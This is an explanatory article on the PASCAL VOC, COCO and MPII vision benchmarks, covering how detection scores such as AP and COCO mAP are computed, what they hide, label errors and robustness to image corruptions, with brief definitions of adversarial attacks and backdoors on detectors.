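# Object detection and pose benchmarks (PASCAL VOC, COCO, MPII) and what their scores say about security

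## What are PASCAL VOC and COCO, and what do they ask of a detector?

PASCAL VOC and COCO are two collections of everyday photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. Computer vision researchers use them as benchmarks by training a model on one part of a collection, running it on photographs it was not trained on, and scoring its output against the human labels. VOC, short for Visual Object Classes, was a yearly competition from 2005 to 2012, funded by PASCAL, a European research network on pattern analysis and machine learning. COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, was released in 2014, and Microsoft paid for the labelling. A third collection, MPII Human Pose, covers only people and the positions of their joints. Security researchers now also use these photographs and scores to measure how much damage an attacker can do to a model and how much of it a defence prevents.

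### Recognition, detection and pose

A model could be given three different tasks on a photograph of a woman walking two dogs past a parked car. In *recognition*, which VOC's organisers call classification, the model gives a confidence that the picture contains at least one dog. In *detection*, it has to find every dog, person and car and give each one a box, a class and a confidence, so a perfect output for this photograph has four boxes. In *pose estimation*, it locates labelled points on the woman's body, called keypoints, such as her wrists, elbows and knees.

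Detection is a much harder test than recognition, and not only because the model has to draw boxes. A recognition model can correctly report a dog for a bad reason, such as the presence of a leash or pavement, which often appear with dogs. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (2010), Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues looked at the photographs without chairs that recognition methods had ranked highest for "chair". They were indoor scenes where one would expect to find a chair.

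A detector has to say where an object is, so guessing from the surroundings helps less, though it can still help. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by enough, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). Average precision (AP) then summarizes all the boxes for a class in one number, here from 0 to 100. One baseline in the 2007 competition put a single box in the middle of every picture, covering 51% of it, and took its confidence from a model applied to the whole picture. It scored 20.8 on cats, compared with 24.0 for the best real detector. The baseline came this close because people tend to photograph their cats close up and in the centre.

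### Why everyone uses the same test photographs

The organisers of both benchmarks divide their photographs into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set, and researchers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as which of two variants to keep. The test set is for the final score. The model must not have learned from it, because a model that had memorised the photograph of the woman and her dogs would box them perfectly but might still fail on a new photograph.

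A shared test set lets laboratories compare their scores. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) recall in *Microsoft COCO* that early face detectors ran on various ad hoc datasets, so readers could not easily tell whether a higher score came from a better method or easier pictures. VOC's organisers gave everyone the same photographs, split and scoring code. The code turned out to matter as much as the pictures. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the years 2008 to 2012, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report that when a competition doesn't provide scoring code, some papers average over images and others over classes, so their results can't be compared.

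The labels also have to be complete. In LabelMe, an earlier web project, volunteers marked whichever objects they liked. Such data is fine for training, but VOC's organisers judged it unsuitable for testing because a detector that correctly boxed an unmarked dog would be penalised.

The PASCAL VOC organisers released the test labels in 2005, and some groups ran many settings on the test set and reported only the best one. In 2007 the organisers published the labels only after the competition, but they later saw some evidence of the same practice. From 2008 they kept the labels private and had researchers submit their models' outputs for scoring. They also considered having participants submit their programs instead, so that participants would never see the test photographs, but the cost of running everybody's software put them off.

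### What is in VOC

The first competition reused existing datasets and had four classes: car, motorbike, bicycle and person. The organisers increased this to ten classes in 2006 and twenty in 2007, and the number stayed at twenty after that. The twenty classes are person, seven vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike, train), six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep) and six household objects (bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa, TV or monitor).

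For the 2007 set, the organisers wanted photographs that nobody had taken with object recognition in mind. The 2006 set had included photographs from a Microsoft research collection, in which the objects tended to be large, well lit and central. For 2007, a program downloaded 500,000 photographs from Flickr using a wide range of search words. The searches for "chair" included "living room", which brings in chairs that are merely part of the scene. Annotators met at the University of Leeds, considered 44,269 of the photographs and labelled 24,640 objects in 9,963 of them. One of the organisers then checked every annotation and marked some objects as "difficult" because they were tiny, dark or mostly hidden. The scoring code ignores difficult objects, so finding or missing one doesn't change a detector's score.

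The classes vary widely in size. The 2007 set has 9,218 people, more than a third of all its objects, but only 421 dining tables. The organisers attribute this to Flickr, where most pictures are snapshots of family and friends and other objects appear by accident. Towards the end of annotation, they had to search specifically for sheep and buses.

From 2009 on, the organisers added new photographs each year and kept every old one in its original subset, so a 2012 method could be scored on the 2009 test set to measure progress. Everingham and colleagues report in their retrospective that the training and validation data had grown to 11,540 images with 31,561 objects by 2012. The University of Waikato, which offers the data for download, gives 11,530 images and 27,450 objects. It is unclear why the object counts differ by 13%, and either pair of figures may appear in later papers.

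Recognition and detection were the main tasks throughout. In 2007 the organisers added segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel, and in 2010 they added a task on actions such as phoning or riding a horse. The "person layout" task, also new in 2007, was close to pose estimation. A model had to draw a box around a person's head and around each hand and foot. The organisers chose boxes over joints because annotators cannot place a joint with much certainty. One team entered that year, and its AP was zero. The organisers later relaxed the scoring, but the 2012 competition drew no complete entry. The pose work that later security papers build on uses other data.

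### What is in COCO

Lin and colleagues created COCO because they were dissatisfied with the pictures that researchers were using. They observe that the top web search results for "bike" show a bike in profile, unobstructed, near the centre of a neatly composed photo. They call such pictures iconic, and they suspected that models did fairly well on them but badly on a bike in the background or half hidden behind a car.

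The COCO team drew candidate categories from the VOC classes and a subset of the 1,200 most frequent words for visible objects. They also asked several children aged four to eight to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. This gave 272 candidates. The co-authors voted on each from 1 to 5, for how common, useful and varied it was, and dropped those for which they could not easily collect more than 5,000 examples. Ninety-one categories remained, including all twenty from VOC.

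Detection papers refer to COCO's 80 classes because Lin and colleagues left eleven other categories without outlines in the 2014 release. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous; blenders and hair brushes were too rare; mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were too ambiguous; and plates were too easy to confuse with bowls, and desks with dining tables.

The COCO team searched Flickr for pairs of categories to get cluttered pictures. A search for "dog" tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame, while a search for "dog + car" returns pictures like the one of the woman on her walk, which usually contain several other categories too. The team also paired objects with forty kinds of scene, kept at most five photographs that any one photographer had taken within a short time, and had online workers remove invalid or iconic pictures from grids of 128 candidates.

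COCO has 328,000 images in total, with 2.5 million labelled individual objects (instances). An average COCO image has 7.7 instances, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single object category, compared with more than 60% in PASCAL VOC. COCO's objects are also smaller on average.

Lin and colleagues measured how much harder this makes the pictures. They trained the deformable parts model, a standard detector of the time, on VOC 2012 and tested it on both collections for the twenty shared classes. It averaged 29.6 AP on VOC and 16.9 on COCO. A second copy, trained on COCO, scored 26.8 on VOC and 19.1 on COCO. Even when nobody has tampered with the images, a detector's score depends on the set of photographs as well as the model.

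| Set | Classes | Training and validation images | Test images | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 20 | 5,011 | 4,952 | public since the competition ended |
| VOC 2012 | 20 | 11,540 | roughly as many | withheld |
| COCO, 2014 release | 80 | 123,287 | 40,775 | withheld |

The last column matters for security work because a researcher who wants to alter photographs and rescore a detector on their own machine needs the true labels. The VOC 2007 test set and COCO's validation images are therefore the convenient choices, but other researchers have also had the most opportunity to tune their models on these images.

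### How COCO got its labels

VOC's organisers used trained annotators and could supervise their work. COCO's 2.5 million instances were too many for this approach, so Lin and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and split the labelling into stages that people with little training could do.

In the first stage, category labelling, workers marked which of the 91 categories appeared in each image. Asking about every category separately would have cost too much, so the team sorted them into eleven groups. For the dog-walking photograph, a worker would first see the animal group and drag a dog icon onto one of the two dogs. The worker could skip the group for kitchen objects at a glance. Eight workers labelled each image, and a category counted as present if even one of them had marked it, because later stages could remove a false mark but not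 recover a missed one. If each worker has at least an even chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most $0.5^8$, or about 0.4%. In a check against seven of the co-authors, eight workers together found more of the categories than any single co-author did. This stage took about 20,000 worker hours.

In the second stage, instance spotting, workers placed a cross on every object of a given category, up to ten per image, so a second dog in an image was marked at this stage. The interface showed them the object an earlier worker had found and gave them a magnifying glass for small objects. Eight workers again labeled each image, and the stage took about 10,000 hours.

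The third stage, segmentation, took by far the most time. Workers traced the outline of each instance, with only one worker per instance to save money. Every 1,000 outlines took over 22 hours of work, or about 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. The first attempts were coarse, so the team made every worker pass a training task for each category, and about one in three passed. Each box that a detector is scored against is the tightest rectangle around one of these outlines.

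Only one worker drew each outline, so the team added a fourth stage, verification. Workers saw grids of 64 outlines and picked out the poor ones. Four in each grid were known to be bad, and a worker's answers counted only if they caught at least three of these. Three workers first checked each outline. If any of them objected, two more checked it, and unless four of the five approved, the team discarded the outline and put the object back in the queue. Lin and colleagues give no hours for verification. The other three stages add up to about 85,000 hours, but the figure in the paper's discussion is "over 70,000". The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version, since the team raised the number of workers in the first two stages to eight only after first publishing the work.

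In crowded scenes, such as people in a stadium or bananas on a truck, workers outlined ten to fifteen objects individually and painted over the rest as one region. The scoring code ignores detections in that region.

### The vocabulary of attack

An attacker may want the detector to miss the woman in the photograph, label one of her dogs as a cat, or draw a box where there is nothing.

A model's *clean score* is its score on the benchmark's original test images. Its *robust score* is the same metric computed on attacked versions of those images. A robust score is meaningful only if the attack is specified.

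An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. It can be spread over the whole picture and so faint that a person sees no difference. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change that the attacker may make, and it is often a limit per pixel. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th colour value in the image, with values running from 0 to 1. The attacker must then keep

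$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a common choice, each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

An *adversarial patch* is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image and designed to mislead the model. It could be a printed square on the woman's coat, and the attacker can usually choose any colours within it.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can calculate which change to each pixel would reduce its accuracy most. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the change on one model and uses it against another, hoping that both make the same mistakes.

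A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, is in the image. A detector with a backdoor might draw a correct box around the woman in every ordinary photograph but miss her whenever she wears a certain sticker.

### What the organisers set out to test

Neither benchmark was designed to measure security, and neither founding paper mentions an attacker. Everingham and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the goal of VOC was to study recognition methods on "a wide spectrum of natural images", so they required objects to vary in size, orientation, pose, lighting, position and how much of each one is hidden. Lin and colleagues name three research problems for COCO, which are recognizing objects in non-iconic views, reasoning from context, and locating objects precisely. The difficulties in both collections come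 from the pictures amateur photographers happened to take, whereas an attacker picks difficulties because a particular model handles them badly.

The VOC paper comes closest to discussing security when it replies to critics. In 2008, Pinto and colleagues had argued for computer-rendered test images, because an experimenter can vary one condition at a time and already knows the right answer for each image. VOC's organisers preferred real photographs because they preserve the correlations found in the real world, which synthetic images cannot be expected to do. That choice is reasonable for a benchmark of ordinary performance, but it leaves out the deliberate, controlled changes to images that a test of attacks needs.

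The organisers did worry about misconduct by competitors, who could label the test photographs by hand. They said they relied on people's honesty and the short time before the deadline to prevent this. In the later retrospective, Everingham and colleagues write that researchers had used VOC in ways the organisers "did not have in mind at all". Their examples are studies of dataset bias and of object attributes, such as whether a thing has wheels.

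## How is a detection score computed, and what can it hide?

For a test set, a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. The benchmark's scoring code marks each box as correct or incorrect, ranks all the boxes by confidence, and summarizes the ranking for each class as an average precision (AP). Papers report the mean AP over all classes, called mAP. Each step discards information, some of which matters to a person who relies on the detector to raise an alarm.

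### Which boxes count as correct

A predicted box $B_p$ almost never coincides exactly with the true box $B_t$, so the code measures how much they overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_t)}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_t)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the true box around the woman with the dogs is 100 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size 33 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 67 columns of pixels and together cover 133, so the IoU is just over 0.5. VOC requires an IoU above 0.5, so this box would barely pass. Everingham and colleagues set the threshold low because the true boxes are imprecise too. If a person's arms and legs are spread, where the box should end is partly a matter of opinion.

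Each true object can be matched to only one box. The scoring code goes through the boxes of a class from the most to the least confident and matches each one to a true object that it overlaps enough and that isn't already matched. A matched box counts as a hit, and an unmatched box counts as false. If a detector draws five boxes around one dog, the code counts one hit and four false boxes. Detectors therefore usually end with a step called non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box if it overlaps heavily with a more confident box of the same class.

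### From a ranked list to average precision

*Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits. *Recall* is the share of the true objects that it has found. If the first $k$ boxes in the ranking contain $h$ hits, and the test set has $N$ true objects of the class, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h}{N}.$$

Keeping only the most confident boxes usually gives high precision and low recall. Keeping more boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision.

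Take a test set with five dogs and a detector that draws six boxes labelled "dog".

| Rank by confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 1.000 | 0.2 |
| 2 | hit | 1.000 | 0.4 |
| 3 | false | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 4 | hit | 0.750 | 0.6 |
| 5 | false | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 6 | hit | 0.667 | 0.8 |

The detector never finds the fifth dog, so recall stops at 0.8. Precision goes up and down along the way, and both benchmarks smooth out these wiggles before they compute AP. At each recall level $r$, they use the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one:

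$$p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')$$

In the example, the smoothed precision is 1 for recall up to 0.4, 0.75 from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.667 from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0 above 0.8.

AP is the average height of this smoothed curve, but the benchmarks have used three different rules for taking the average. Until 2009, VOC read the curve at eleven recall levels, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

$$\frac{5(1) + 2(0.75) + 2(0.667) + 2(0)}{11} = 0.712$$

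From 2010, VOC used the exact area under the curve, as Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, explain:

$$0.4(1) + 0.2(0.75) + 0.2(0.667) = 0.683$$

COCO reads the curve at 101 recall levels, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on:

$$\frac{41(1) + 20(0.75) + 20(0.667) + 20(0)}{101} = 0.686$$

The same six boxes therefore score 71.2, 68.3 or 68.6 on the 100-point scale. The eleven-point rule gives the highest figure here because five of its eleven readings fall in the first 40% of the recall range, where this detector has perfect precision.

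VOC's organisers dropped that rule because it was too crude to separate methods with low AP. Under the old rule, a detector that finds 1% of the dogs without a false box scores 1/11, or 9.1 points, and so does one that finds 9% of them. The area rule gives them 1 and 9 points. AP scores from two papers on the same VOC images can therefore differ by a few points because the papers used different rules, so a reader comparing them has to check which rule each used.

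### COCO's ten thresholds

VOC's rule counts a box with an IoU of 0.51 the same as a perfect box. COCO's scoring code, *COCOeval* (Dollar and Lin, 2015), repeats the matching and the AP calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. COCO mAP is the mean over all ten thresholds and all classes, and COCO papers often call it "AP".

A box with an IoU of 0.62 counts as a hit at three of the ten thresholds (0.50, 0.55 and 0.60) and as a false box at the other seven. For the woman's 100-pixel box, an IoU of 0.62 corresponds to a sideways error of about 23 pixels. To pass at 0.95, the box could be off by less than 3 pixels.

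Imagine a detector that finds every object, draws no false boxes, and places every box with an IoU of 0.62. Its mAP at IoU 0.5 is 100, and its COCO mAP is 30. A second detector places its boxes perfectly but finds only 30% of the objects in each class. Its COCO mAP is about 31. The first detector would make an excellent burglar alarm and the second would miss most burglars, but the second one has the slightly higher COCO score. (Their mAP at IoU 0.5 would tell them apart immediately, which is one reason to report both.)

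COCO's code also computes separate scores for small, medium and large objects. An object is small if it covers fewer than $32^2$ = 1,024 pixels, large if it covers more than $96^2$ = 9,216, and medium in between. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), 41% of COCO's objects are small and 24% are large. If people look tiny because the camera is mounted high on a building, the score for small objects is more relevant than the overall score. The same code scores keypoints using object keypoint similarity (OKS) instead of IoU.

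### Losing a whole class

Suppose a detector has an AP of 80 on people, and an attacker finds a way to make it miss everybody. Its AP on people falls to 0. If nothing else changes, mAP falls by

$$\frac{80}{80} = 1 \text{ point over COCO's 80 classes,} \qquad \frac{80}{20} = 4 \text{ points over VOC's 20.}$$

The detector is now useless for guarding a building, but its COCO score has barely changed. An improvement of 1.02 points on each of the other 79 classes would more than cancel the loss. So if a robust score is one point below the clean score, the attack may have made detection slightly worse for every class, or it may have made the detector miss every person. The AP for each class shows which.

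mAP gives every class the same weight, regardless of how many objects it has or how much anyone cares about it. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues point out in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) that COCO's 2017 validation set contains only nine toasters. A detector that finds one more toaster can gain about 11 points of AP on that class, or 0.14 points of mAP. If a detector starts with the same AP on toasters and people, missing every toaster lowers its mAP as much as missing every person.

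### False boxes at the bottom of the list

Suppose the detector in the example with six boxes and five dogs adds 100 false boxes, all less confident than the sixth. The extra boxes match no new dogs, so recall stays at 0.8, the smoothed curve doesn't change, and AP is still 0.683. But only four of the 106 boxes are hits, so the precision of the full list drops from 67% to under 4%.

False boxes lower AP when they rank above hits. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector that draws ten boxes for ten objects, and nine of the boxes are hits. If the false box ranks first, AP is 0.81, and if it ranks last, AP is 0.90. This is sensible, since a high-confidence mistake is worse than a low-confidence one. But it also means that a detector can raise its AP by adding many low-confidence guesses, because a correct guess raises AP and wrong guesses ranked below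 the last hit don't lower it.

Jena and colleagues found that real models do this. They studied instance segmentation, where models draw outlines instead of boxes but AP is otherwise calculated the same way. In one comparison, a more lenient way of removing duplicates added five hits and 286 false detections, and the false ones did not lower AP. In another, AP on aeroplanes rose by 1 point while the number of false detections tripled. They also cite DETR, a widely used detector whose developers substituted the second-highest-scoring class whenever "background" scored highest for a box. This raised mAP by 2 points and made DETR report 100 objects in every image.

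*COCOeval* limits this kind of guessing only loosely. COCO's written notes, which ztlevi copied into an online notebook, set a limit of 100 boxes per image across all classes, but the code applies that limit to each class separately.

*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) tested an extreme case on COCO's 2017 validation images by giving every true object a perfect box with 100% confidence, then adding duplicates with 90% confidence. The mAP was still perfect. The paper judged this behaviour inappropriate for evaluating detectors meant for real-world use.

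How much these extra boxes matter in practice depends on the user's alarm threshold. If the false boxes all have a confidence below 0.1 and the alarm fires at 0.5, nobody will see them. If they have a confidence of 0.6, a guard will have to check every one. AP is the same in both cases, provided the hits rank above the false boxes.

### Confidences and alarms

AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their values. If every confidence a detector gives is halved, the ranking stays the same, and so do AP and mAP. But an alarm set at 0.5 no longer fires for any object whose original confidence was below 1. For example, an object that used to score 0.9 now scores 0.45.

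If an attack on the test images halved every confidence, the robust score would equal the clean score even though the attack had stopped the alarm from firing. An attack that lowered confidences in only some of the images would usually reduce AP, because hits in those images would fall below false boxes from other images. The size of the drop would depend on how many false boxes those hits fell below, which has little to do with whether the alarm still fires.

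AP also doesn't show where to set the confidence threshold for an alarm. Oksuz and colleagues mention a video system that kept only boxes with a confidence above 0.8, whatever their class. They found that the best threshold for several common detectors on COCO varied a lot between classes and between detectors. So a user who switches to a detector with a higher mAP but keeps the old threshold could end up with a worse alarm.

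Evaluators can choose a threshold first and then score the detector at that threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous rip currents at beaches, tried several thresholds for each model on the validation images and picked the one with the best $F_2$ score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. It then fixed this threshold before scoring the model on the test images. A security evaluation could do the same, and count how many people the detector still finds at the chosen threshold once the attack begins.

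Oksuz and colleagues proposed a different measure, LRP error, which also depends on a threshold. Let $n_h$, $n_f$ and $n_m$ be the numbers of hits, false boxes and missed objects at some confidence threshold. If a hit must have an IoU of at least $\tau$, then

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{1}{n_h + n_f + n_m}\left(\sum_{\text{hits}} \frac{1 - \text{IoU}}{1 - \tau} + n_f + n_m\right).$$

LRP assigns an error of 1 to each false box or missed object, and an error between 0 and 1 to each hit, depending on how badly placed the box is. The lowest LRP over all thresholds is the detector's score for a class, and the threshold that produces it is the recommended one. In the duplicates test in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, the best threshold removed all the duplicates, so LRP also rated the detector as perfect, even though a user who set a lower threshold would still see them.

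Some newer models don't give usable confidences. *Éclair* (2025) presents a model that reads documents and outputs the boxes of text, tables and other elements in sequence. Without confidences to rank the boxes, there is only one precision and one recall, so the area under the curve isn't meaningful. A low mAP for such a model may mainly reflect how it produces its output.

### Why researchers still compare methods this way

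These problems are serious for anyone who has to rely on one detector, but AP was designed to compare methods, and I think it's hard to fault it for that.

VOC's organisers, Everingham and colleagues, did not know what their benchmark would be used for, or whether a missed cyclist would be worse than a false alarm. To avoid setting an arbitrary weight for each kind of error, they scored the whole trade-off between precision and recall. They also could not use plain accuracy. Many detectors of the time checked thousands of empty regions for every region with an object, so a program that never reported anything would have been right about almost every region.

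It also makes sense for a competition to use only the ranking of the confidences and ignore their values. One method's 0.9 may mean the same as another's 0.6, and a ranking lets the organisers compare methods without converting between scales. Weighting classes equally keeps the person class, by far the most common in VOC, from dominating the result. Because AP covers all levels of recall, a method that only recognizes cars from the side can't get a high score on cars, however precise it is.

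A small difference in mAP may not mean that one method is better than another. In their retrospective, Everingham and colleagues used bootstrap sampling to check whether a winner was really better than the runner-up or effectively tied with it. They drew many random samples from the test results and rescored the methods on each one.

### Finding out which errors lowered the score

Two detectors with the same AP can make very different mistakes. Oksuz and colleagues constructed three detectors that all have an AP of 0.5 on the same image. One finds half of the objects and draws no false boxes, another finds all of them but draws a near-duplicate of each, and the third is in between.

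*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a tool that sorts a detector's errors into six types. By default, it counts a box as well placed if its IoU with a true object is at least 0.5, badly placed if the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5, and on the background if the IoU is lower.

| Error type | Example from the dog-walking photograph |
|---|---|
| Classification | a well-placed box around a dog, labelled "cat" |
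| Localization | a badly placed box on a dog, labelled "dog" |
| Both | a badly placed box on a dog, labelled "cat" |
| Duplicate | a second well-placed "dog" box around the same dog |
| Background | a "dog" box on an empty stretch of pavement |
| Missed object | a dog with no box that the first two error types would explain |

TIDE corrects all the errors of one type, recomputes AP, and reports the gain. This is more informative than counting errors, because a high-confidence false box lowers AP more than a low-confidence one. In the earlier example of six boxes for five dogs, if both false boxes were on the background, deleting them would raise AP under the area rule from 68.3 to 80.0, a gain of 11.7 points. To correct for the missed dog, TIDE removes it from the count of true objects, which raises AP from 68.3 to 85.4, a gain of 17.1 points.

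Bolya and colleagues start from the original detector each time because the order of the corrections changes the result. COCO's own analysis tool corrects one error type after another and keeps the earlier corrections. In the example, correcting the background errors would add 11.7 points if the tool did it first and 14.6 if it did it last. When Bolya and colleagues changed the order for a real detector, background errors appeared much less important.

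Which errors matter depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues note that a tumour detector must find the tumour, though a doctor can correct the box by hand, but a robot that grasps objects needs precise boxes. For an alarm, missed people would probably matter most. A security researcher could run TIDE on the clean and the attacked images to see which types of error the attack increased.

TIDE works only from the detector's output, so it can't explain why an error happened. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined the inside of detectors to learn why they missed objects, and found that the errors TIDE labels as localization mostly came from the part of the detector that assigns classes. A defender who saw many localization errors under attack and responded by improving how the detector places its boxes might be working on the wrong part.

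## How far can a high score be trusted on ordinary photographs?

Some of the errors that a tool like TIDE counts against a detector are errors in the labels. A detector can also do well on COCO's photographs and badly on pictures that differ from them only in weather or style. Both problems arise without an attacker and limit what a high clean score means.

### The best scores

The deformable parts model scored 19.1 AP on COCO in 2014, but that score covers only twenty classes and predates the ten-threshold rule, so it probably overstates how good the detector was. Faster R-CNN, a 2015 neural network design that researchers still use as a baseline, gets about 37 COCO mAP in its common versions. The best detector reached 50.6 in 2019, and by mid-2023 *detrex* (2023) listed one at 65.0.

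*DINOv3* (2025) reports 65.6, or 66.1 when the detector also looks at altered copies of each photograph and combines the results. DINOv3 is a *backbone*, the part of a detector that turns an image into numerical features, which the rest of the detector uses to predict boxes and classes. Its developers kept all 7 billion of its parameters fixed while training a much smaller detector on top. Later models may have scored slightly higher. The record rose by about 14 points between 2019 and 2023, but only about 1 point in the next two years.

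Detectors fast enough for live video score lower. *YOLO26* (2026) reports scores of 59.9 for the largest RF-DETR model and 56.5 for DEIM-D-FINE-X, which is about half the size. Both figures come from a leaderboard run by the company Roboflow.

### Errors in the labels

*DINOv3* describes performance on COCO as "mostly saturated". A score of 66 can be near the practical limit, because a detector would have to reproduce every quirk of COCO's annotators to reach 100.

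Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) measured how much these quirks matter in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*. Their employer, the data-labelling company Sama, had as many as 500 annotators at a time relabel COCO's training and validation images. The annotators traced outlines tightly and split crowds into individuals where they could. The resulting dataset, Sama-COCO, has more labelled objects than COCO in 47 of the 80 classes. The researchers then scored Sama's labels against COCO's, as if a detector had produced them, and got only 48.3 mAP. In the reverse test, COCO's labels scored 47.0.

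Many detectors have scored above 48. It isn't a ceiling, because human labels lack the confidences that AP relies on, and Sama had told its annotators to ignore objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. But I think it suggests that a detector scoring 66 has learned how COCO's annotators draw boxes, as well as how to find objects. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect this too. They trained the same Faster R-CNN once on each set of labels. The version trained on COCO's labels scored 1.9 points higher than the other when tested against COCO's labels, and 1.8 points lower against Sama's.

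*Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the outlines drawn around objects. COCO's annotators drew polygons, so curved edges are coarse and the finger holes in a pair of scissors count as part of the scissors. Some outlines of a television include the figurines in front of it, while others exclude them. A bunch of bananas may be labelled as one object or several. In the validation set, 410 pairs of outlines overlap almost completely, often because the same armchair is labelled as both a "chair" and a "couch".

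COCO-ReM is a revised version of COCO. Its team redrew the outlines with SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to, and inspected the validation outlines by hand. They took most of the missing objects from LVIS, a later labelling of COCO's images with 1,203 classes. COCO-ReM has 40,689 validation objects, compared with COCO's 36,781.

All fifty detectors that Singh and colleagues tested scored higher on COCO-ReM for outlining objects, as opposed to drawing boxes around them, and the best one gained 7.7 points. For four strong models, redrawing the outlines raised the average score from 49.6 to 57.3, and later changes, mostly added objects, lowered it to 55.5. The gains came at IoU thresholds of 0.75 and above, while scores at 0.5 hardly changed, so the gains mostly don't matter to someone who only needs to know roughly where a person is.

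The ranking also changed. Mask2Former, which draws sharp outlines, overtook ViTDet, which draws coarser ones. SAM drew the new outlines, so they may favour detectors that draw in a similar style, though the manual inspection should limit this bias.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) looked mainly for missing objects, and this time the scores fell. Crowd workers marked every object they could see in COCO's 5,000 validation images, and at least eleven people voted on each object's class. The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, to 51,487. Experts who checked 600 images found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects and the new labels missed 6.1%.

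These figures seem inconsistent. If COCO had missed only 13.1% of its objects, a complete set would have about 42,300. The gap probably comes from crowds, because the new labels include individuals inside COCO's painted-over regions.

Most of the added objects are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators, the number of missing objects fell from 16,219 to 2,685. Small objects are hard to find, which explains most of the drop in scores. On the new labels, Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, fell from 56.9 to 52.1, and Faster R-CNN fell from 47.1 to 43.1. The ranking of the six detectors changed little. RT-DETR-L scored 0.7 points above YOLOv8-L on the old labels and 0.6 below it on the new ones, and one other neighbouring pair also swapped places.

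VOC also leaves some objects unlabeled. The same project added labels for 8.6% more objects in the VOC 2012 training and validation images, and every detector's score dropped there as well.

Mistakes in COCO's labels carry over to other tests built on them. POPE, for example, tests whether models that answer questions about pictures report objects that aren't there, using COCO's labels as the answer key. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the key, and the ranking of the models changed considerably.

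A lead of one or two points on COCO can therefore come from the labels. A lead of ten almost certainly doesn't.

### Test photographs in the training data

Keeping the test photographs out of training was fairly simple when researchers trained detectors on COCO's training set and little else. Many developers now start from a backbone trained on a very large collection of images, often from the web. COCO's photographs came from Flickr, so such a collection could easily include some of the test images.

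*Robust Onion* (2026), a test of detectors on degraded images, points out that COCO and LVIS use the same photographs but divide them differently into training, validation and test sets. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other may therefore test on photographs the model has already seen, unless they remove the overlap first. There is little evidence that this has raised scores.

How much a model would gain from having test photographs in its training data depends on whether their labels were included. A backbone trained on a test photograph without its labels learns much less about the right answer than a detector trained on the photograph and its boxes. Developers could measure the effect by searching their training images for copies of the test photographs and rescoring the model with those photographs left out of the test.

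### Noise, blur and fog

A different way to check a high score is to change the photographs. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied fifteen common corruptions to the test images of COCO, VOC and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. If $P_{c,s}$ is a detector's score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corrupted score is the plain average

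$$\frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}.$$

Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, which has many small objects.

Michaelis and colleagues then tried to improve these results by changing the training images. They repainted each one in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures, and trained Faster R-CNN in three ways. These are its results on COCO:

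| Training images | Clean score | Corrupted score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary and repainted | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Repainted only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |

Someone choosing by clean score would pick the first detector, which leads the second by 1.7 points on clean images but trails it by 2.2 on corrupted ones. The share of its clean score that a detector keeps on corrupted images can also mislead, since the third detector keeps the largest share but scores lowest on both clean and corrupted images.

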